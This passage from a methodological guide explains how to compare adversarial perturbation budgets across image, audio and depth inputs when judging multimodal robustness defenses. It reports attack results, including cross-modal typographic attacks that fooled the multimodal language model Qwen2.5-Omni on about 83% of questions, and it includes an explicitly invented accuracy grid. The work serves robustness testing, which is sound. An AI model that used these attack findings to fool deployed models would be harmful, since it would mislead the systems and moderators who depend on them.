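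The reported gains are ranges over modalities and metrics. Averaging them into one number per task would give a result that depends on budgets in unrelated units. The table shows this problem for kitchen actions, where the average weights each attacked modality equally. LEL and Gating are the two earlier robust methods.

| Method | Clean | Video attacked | Motion attacked | Audio attacked | Average under attack |
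|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEL | 30.5% | 6.6% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Gating | 30.6% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| Odd-one-out | 31.4% | 16.8% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 20.3% |
| Trained without the attacked input | – | 21.9% | 23.8% | 25.6% | 23.8% |

The odd-one-out method beats Gating by 11.2 points on average. If the tester reduced the audio budget to zero, the audio column would show the clean accuracies, and the average gain would fall to 6.4 points. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the choice of 0.8 as the audio budget. At the tested budgets, the odd-one-out method leads in every column, so it would win with any weighting of the columns, including a score such as UAR, which divides the results for each attack by a constant.

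The ranking of LEL and Gating is less certain. Gating has the higher average only because of its lead on motion. An attacker who can pick the most damaging modality for the whole test would choose video against both, and LEL would then be slightly ahead. The average corresponds to an attacker who picks each modality equally often. That attacker is a little unrealistic here, because the motion input is optical flow, which software computes from the video. Altering the motion without altering the video would require access to the data inside the system.

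Attacking features instead of inputs also changes the order of LEL and Gating on audio. In *Supplementary Materials*, Yang, Lin and colleagues allow a perturbation of strength 3 on the features of each modality. Gating then leads on all three modalities, by 7.6% to 3.1% on audio. In the input-space test, LEL led on audio by 8.0% to 7.0%. Clean accuracies also differ between the two tests (23.9% and 30.5% for LEL), so the models were probably trained differently and the budget may not be the only cause.

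Equal budgets can be just as hard to interpret as unequal ones. In the KITTI test, a budget of 16/256 allows a slight change in colour, but in a depth map that represents distances from 0 to 80 m on a linear scale, it allows a shift of 5 m. The largest gain for cars, 48.2 points, came from attacks on one of these depth maps, compared with 27.9 points for attacks on the colour image. An average over the three inputs would therefore give two thirds of its weight to depth-map attacks, which could move an object by more than the length of a car.

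The last row of the table of kitchen results shows the accuracy of models trained without the attacked modality. No attack on that modality can affect this accuracy, so it is a reference point that doesn't depend on perturbation size. The odd-one-out method reaches 77% of it when the attacker alters the video, 93% for motion and 86% for audio. The method therefore falls furthest short on video, although its gain over LEL and Gating is smallest on motion. Yang and colleagues test only single-source adversaries and leave attacks on several modalities at once to future work. An all-source adversary could make the altered inputs agree with one another, so the method's lead might not hold.

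### Noise levels chosen by the defender

Some defenses add noise, which raises the same problem of units. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) protects multimodal language models by adding Gaussian noise to images and audio. The model answers a question once for each of nine noisy copies and once for the original input. The defense sorts the answers into two groups by similarity and returns the most central answer from the larger group.

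With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the defense lowered the average success rate of an image attack on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B from 41% to 24%. Su and colleagues recommend a noise level of 0.1 to 0.2 based on image tests and leave audio tests to future work.

If a noise level of 0.1 applies to pixel values on [0,1] and audio samples on [−1,1], the running example's image would have an SNR of 14 dB and the clip 0 dB, with noise as strong as the speech. Matching the image's SNR would require an audio noise level of 0.02. A tester who used 0.1 for both could find that the defense works on images but ruins speech recognition, when a lower audio noise level might have worked well.

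## Running and reporting a cross-modality comparison

A tester should state which normalization they use to compare budgets across modalities, repeat the comparison with a second one, and report where the results disagree. It is best to choose both normalizations before the first attack, because a tester who has seen the accuracies may pick one that favours a particular model, even without meaning to.

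### Before the first attack

The tester first writes down whether the comparison is meant to predict a real attack, find out what a model is sensitive to, or rank defenses. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because no experiment can contradict a robustness claim that omits them. A developer who claims only that a model resists "small changes to image and sound" can dismiss any successful attack as too large.

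Readers also need the scale and units of each input at the point where the attack changes it. *SyncBreaker* (2026), which attacks software that animates a portrait to match a recording, limits image changes to 16/255 and audio changes by peak amplitude. It also gives the portrait size (512×512) and the sampling rate (16 kHz), which are needed to compute the size of a perturbation. Without such details, readers can't interpret a limit like Chen and colleagues' 0.0005 on audio.

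Preprocessing can also change a budget's units. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) treats each model's rescaling of pixel values as part of the classifier, so all its budgets refer to raw pixels on [0,1]. For audio, a tester can do the same by attacking the waveform and treating the spectrogram computation as part of the model.

The tester then picks a normalization that fits the purpose and a second one that rests on a different assumption. For example, the tester could pair equal SNR with human detection or, for a car, a physical limit with sensor noise. Equal SNR and an equal fraction of the standard deviation make a poor pair because both depend only on the size of the signal.

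### Which attacks to run

For each modality, the budgets should range from one that barely affects accuracy to one at which the model almost always fails. Multiplying the budget by a constant factor at each step covers this range with few runs.

The largest budgets are worth testing even if no real attacker would use them, because a model that still resists attack at those budgets has probably made adversarial examples harder to find without becoming robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this test to defenses that compress an image before classifying it. Under large budgets and 400 steps of PGD, every model except Hyperprior failed. The paper attributes the exception to gradient masking, in which a defense obscures the gradients the attack follows but does not remove the adversarial examples.

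Multimodal models need an exception to this rule. If the attacker changes only the image, a good defense may ignore the image and classify the sound. Accuracy then levels off near what the model can achieve from sound alone, however large the image budget. The tester can check this by replacing the image with a blank one. Attacking every input with large budgets should still reduce accuracy to chance level or below.

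The tester needs to attack each input alone, split one budget across the inputs, and attack all the inputs together, because testing each input separately can miss the worst case. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) inserted misleading content into the video and audio given to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Attacks that pushed both inputs toward the same wrong answer were stronger than attacks on either input alone. They succeeded on about 83% of both visual and audio questions.

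Each combination of budgets also needs its own attack. Shrinking the result of one large attack to fit smaller budgets saves time, but it can make attacks look much less effective than they are. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations to 16/255 per pixel value, one attack fooled a CIFAR-10 model on 46.7% of images. Enforcing the same limit during the attack raised its success rate by 45 percentage points, and raised another attack's by 88.

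If the tester runs several attacks at the same budgets, an input should count as robust only if it withstands all of them.

### An illustrative accuracy grid

Suppose a video site uses a model to label each clip using one picture and ten seconds of sound. Moderators also review the clips, so an attacker wants to fool the model without the moderators noticing. The site must choose between defenses A and B. The image and audio have the same signal levels as in the running example, but the accuracies and detection results below are invented.

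Equal human detection is a suitable normalization for this comparison. In the invented study, people detect the perturbation equally well (d′ = 1) at 4/255 on the image and 0.0008 on the audio samples, so the image budget is 20 times the audio budget. The second normalization, equal SNR, makes the image budget five times the audio budget, so 4/255 on the image corresponds to 0.0031 on the audio samples.

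The grid shows robust accuracy in percent for A and then B, with the higher figure in bold. The attacker may use both budgets in full, so the first row contains the audio-only attacks and the first column contains the image-only attacks.

| Image budget | Audio 0 | Audio 0.0008 | Audio 0.0031 | Audio 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / 80 | 66 / **76** | 38 / **67** | 12 / **40** |
| 1/255 | **77** / 71 | 62 / **66** | 34 / **56** | 9 / **30** |
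| 4/255 | **68** / 46 | **52** / 41 | 25 / **32** | 5 / **14** |
| 16/255 | **34** / 11 | **20** / 8 | **7** / 5 | 1 / 1 |

Defense A does better toward the lower left of the grid, where the image budget is large compared with the audio budget, and defense B does better toward the upper right. At the budgets matched by detection, 4/255 for images and 0.0008 for audio, A leads by 52% to 41%. At equal SNR, B leads by 66% to 62% at the smallest budgets and 32% to 25% at the middle ones, and both defenses fail at the largest. The detection study supports only one cell of the grid, because the image-to-audio budget ratio of 20 may not hold for stronger or weaker perturbations.

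The tester can find where the ranking reverses by following one row. At an image budget of 4/255, A leads by 11 points when the audio budget is 0.0008 and trails by 7 when it is 0.0031. Interpolating between these gives a tie at an audio budget of about 0.002, where the image budget is about eight times the audio budget. The row for 1/255 gives a similar ratio. B therefore looks more robust when the ratio is below about 8, and A looks more robust when it is higher. The tester can check this estimate by running another attack at an audio budget of 0.002.

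The tester runs the budget-split attacks separately, here with q = 1 and the matched budgets as scale factors:

| Attacker | Matched by detection, A / B | Equal SNR, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | **68** / 46 | **68** / 46 |
| Audio only | 66 / **76** | 38 / **67** |
| Budget-split | **58** / 43 | 35 / **41** |
| All-source | **52** / 41 | 25 / **32** |

The grid also shows which input is weaker under each defense. For B, image and audio attacks do equal damage when the image budget is about 1.6 times the audio budget. Both normalizations use much higher ratios, so the image is B's weaker input under either. For A, the equal-damage ratio is about 20, so the audio is weaker at equal SNR, but the two inputs are about equally weak when detection sets the budgets.

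The grid results support this claim: "A is more robust to image-only attacks and B to audio-only attacks at every budget tested. When an attacker alters both inputs, A is more robust at budgets matched by human detection and B at equal SNR. The order reverses where the image budget (on a [0,1] scale) is about eight times the audio budget (on a [−1,1] scale)." The site has a good reason to choose A because its moderators see and hear the clips, but it can't claim that A is more robust in general.

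Small leads also need a statistical check. If the test has 1,000 clips, A's lead of 7% to 5% in the bottom row amounts to 20 clips. Because both defenses are tested on the same clips, the tester can use McNemar's test, which uses only the inputs where the two results differ. Comparing two attack settings on 700 images, Shirian and colleagues found 18 images on which only the first setting succeeded and 4 on which only the second did. The success rates differed by only 2 percentage points, but the test gave p ≈ 0.004.

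Training and attacks can also vary with the random seed. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a complete accuracy grid, with the mean and standard deviation over three seeds, and generates attacks against each network it evaluates.

### When accuracy rises with the budget

Moving right or down in the grid only adds to the attacker's options, so a rise in measured accuracy means the attack missed adversarial examples.

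Shirian and colleagues found a large error of this kind when they attacked an ImageNet model, ViT-B/16, with a fixed ℓ1 budget and then added a cap on the change to each value. The attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without the cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, even though every perturbation that respects the cap is also valid without it. The true success rate without the cap must therefore be at least 78.75%, so a tester who ran only the uncapped attack would have overestimated robustness by at least 15 points.

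A longer search can reduce such errors. On another ImageNet model, the capped attack beat the uncapped one by 4 points after one run and by 2 points after five. But more computation doesn't always help. In *SoundBreak*, an audio budget of 0.7 produced weaker attacks than some other budgets even after longer optimization. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of models that read voting ballots, traced its attack failures to the numerical problem that Croce and Hein had found in very confident models. Changing the loss function solved it.

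Accuracy can also rise because the tester computed the attack against an earlier version of the model. This may have happened in the tests by Liao and colleagues, where a defended model's audio accuracy rises from 35.4% at 2/255 to 48.3% at 8/255. The tester has to recompute every attack against the complete defended model, including any filter or added network. If the defense uses random noise, the attack should average over that noise.

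A tester may count an adversarial example found at one budget as a success at every larger budget that contains the first. This tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy and prevents the reported accuracy from rising as the budget grows. It also hides evidence that the attack missed examples at larger budgets, so the tester should publish the original accuracy grid as well.

A poor search may miss adversarial examples at every budget, so falling accuracy doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that many-step attacks beat single-step ones, that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate, and that gradient-free attacks do worse than gradient-based ones. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) automates part of this work with six measures computed from the attack's optimization.

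### How much of the budget the attack used

Two attacks with the same budget may produce perturbations of different sizes, so the tester should report the realized magnitude for each modality. A small magnitude is normal for an attack that stops as soon as it succeeds. But if an attack fails after using only half its budget, the tester should try a stronger search before crediting the defense.

Suppose that at 4/255 and 0.0031 in the illustrative grid, the attack on A uses its whole audio budget and the attack on B uses about half. B's 7-point lead may come from this difference in audio noise. To check, the tester can rerun the attack on A, limiting the audio change in each clip to the amount used against B. If A's accuracy rises from 25% to 32%, the difference in noise could explain the whole lead, and the next step is a stronger attack on B.

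In their October 2026 study of ℓ1 attacks, Shirian and colleagues used a matched-magnitude rerun to test whether capped perturbations were more spread out only because the attack used less of its budget. For each image on which the capped attack succeeded, they measured the perturbation's ℓ1 norm and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget.

The difference remained. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the median largest change to any value was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it, although the ℓ1 norms were nearly identical. The rerun fooled the model on 97% of these images. The comparison includes only images on which the capped attack had already worked, so 97% isn't a success rate for the whole test set.

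To measure how widely each perturbation was spread, the researchers used its effective support:

effective support = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

Matching perturbations on one measure of magnitude can leave a large gap in another. A perturbation that changes 100 values by equal amounts has an effective support of 100. The median effective support was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. If two perturbations with these effective supports have the same ℓ1 norm, the more concentrated one has an ℓ2 norm 2.9 times as large and an SNR about 9 dB lower.

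Concentration matters more for some models than for others. In all 18 tests on ordinary models, the attacks kept at least 95% of their success under some cap of 32/255 or less on the largest change. On two models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one of the attacks kept less than 95% of its success at every cap tested. A rule that limits only the total change may therefore rank two defenses differently from one that also limits the largest change.

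*Don't Waste the Noise*, also from October 2026, compares attacks with the same average budget but different local peaks. All the attacks could change pixel values by an average of 4 levels out of 255, with the same local limits of around 12 levels. The table shows results for the paper's importance-guided attack and three ordinary attacks, averaged over four robust ImageNet models.

| Measure | Ordinary attacks | Attack guided by importance |
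|---|---|---|
| Average change, in levels | 4.0 | 3.97 |
| Largest change, in levels | 11.5–13.7 | 16.9 |
| LPIPS | 0.042 | 0.051 |

Across ten models on three datasets, the guided attack's success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than the best ordinary attack's. Reporting only the average change would make the attacks look equal in size, although the guided one changed the image more by both other measures.

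The higher peaks probably don't explain the gain. When the researchers capped every value at exactly 12 levels, the guided attack succeeded just as often in the two tests they ran. They attribute the gain to where the changes were placed. On ImageNet, favouring random regions raised the success rate from 24.0% to 29.2%, and favouring important ones raised it to 36.8%.

The guided attack still didn't find the worst case. It fooled one ImageNet model, Swin-L, on 36% of images, while a specialized ℓ1 attack adapted to the same limits fooled it on 69%. The model's measured robust accuracy on these images was therefore 64% or 31%, depending on the attack. That gap is larger than many published differences between defenses, so a tester should record the attack and its settings as carefully as the budget.

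### Reporting checklist

| Item | What to report | Entry for the illustrative test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and attacker | Reason for the test; attacker's goal, knowledge and access | Choose a defense for moderated clips; attacker knows the defense and can alter image and sound |
| Inputs | Range, size, signal level and point of attack | Pixels on [0,1], RMS 0.5; samples on [−1,1], RMS 0.1; raw inputs |
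| Normalizations | Two rules, their assumptions and the ratios they imply | Detection, 20; equal SNR, 5 |
| Budgets | Norm and all values tested | ℓ∞; image 0 to 16/255, audio 0 to 0.0125 |
| Attackers | Single-source, budget-split with its exponent, and all-source | All three, with q = 1 for the split |
| Attack settings | Algorithm, loss, steps and restarts; model used to compute the attack | Recomputed against A and B separately |
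| Accuracy | Full grid, including clean accuracy, before any corrections | 16 cells per defense |
| Realized magnitude | At least two measures per modality, separately for successes and failures | Median ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms |
| Reversal | Ratio at which the ranking changes, or the range over which it doesn't | About 8 for A against B |
| Uncertainty | Number of inputs, paired test and random seeds | 1,000 clips, McNemar's test, three seeds |
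| Claim | Attacker and budgets in the same statement as the ranking | The claim under the grid |
| Materials | Code, trained models and raw results for each input | Both defenses and all attacks |

### Signs of an unstated exchange rate

The clearest sign of an arbitrary perturbation budget is a single value of ε for several kinds of input, with no explanation of how the researchers scaled the inputs. Separate values can be just as arbitrary if the only justification is that earlier papers used them, or that all the changes are "imperceptible" when people judged only one modality.

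A ranking based on an average over attacked modalities also depends on an exchange rate, as does a claim such as "audio is the most vulnerable input" that gives no budgets. If the researchers tested only one budget per modality, readers can't tell whether slightly different budgets would have reversed the order.

Plotting accuracy against the budget helps, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends such curves over results at a single budget. But the area under a curve is measured in units of the budget, so comparing the areas for images and audio also requires a way to convert one budget into the other.

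When a paper gives results at several budgets, readers can test its ranking by comparing different rows of the table, as in the earlier comparison of UniBind's images at 2/255 with its audio at 8/255. If the order stays the same when one budget is five times larger or smaller, the ranking probably doesn't depend on whether budgets are matched by numerical value or by SNR, at least for signals like those in the running example.
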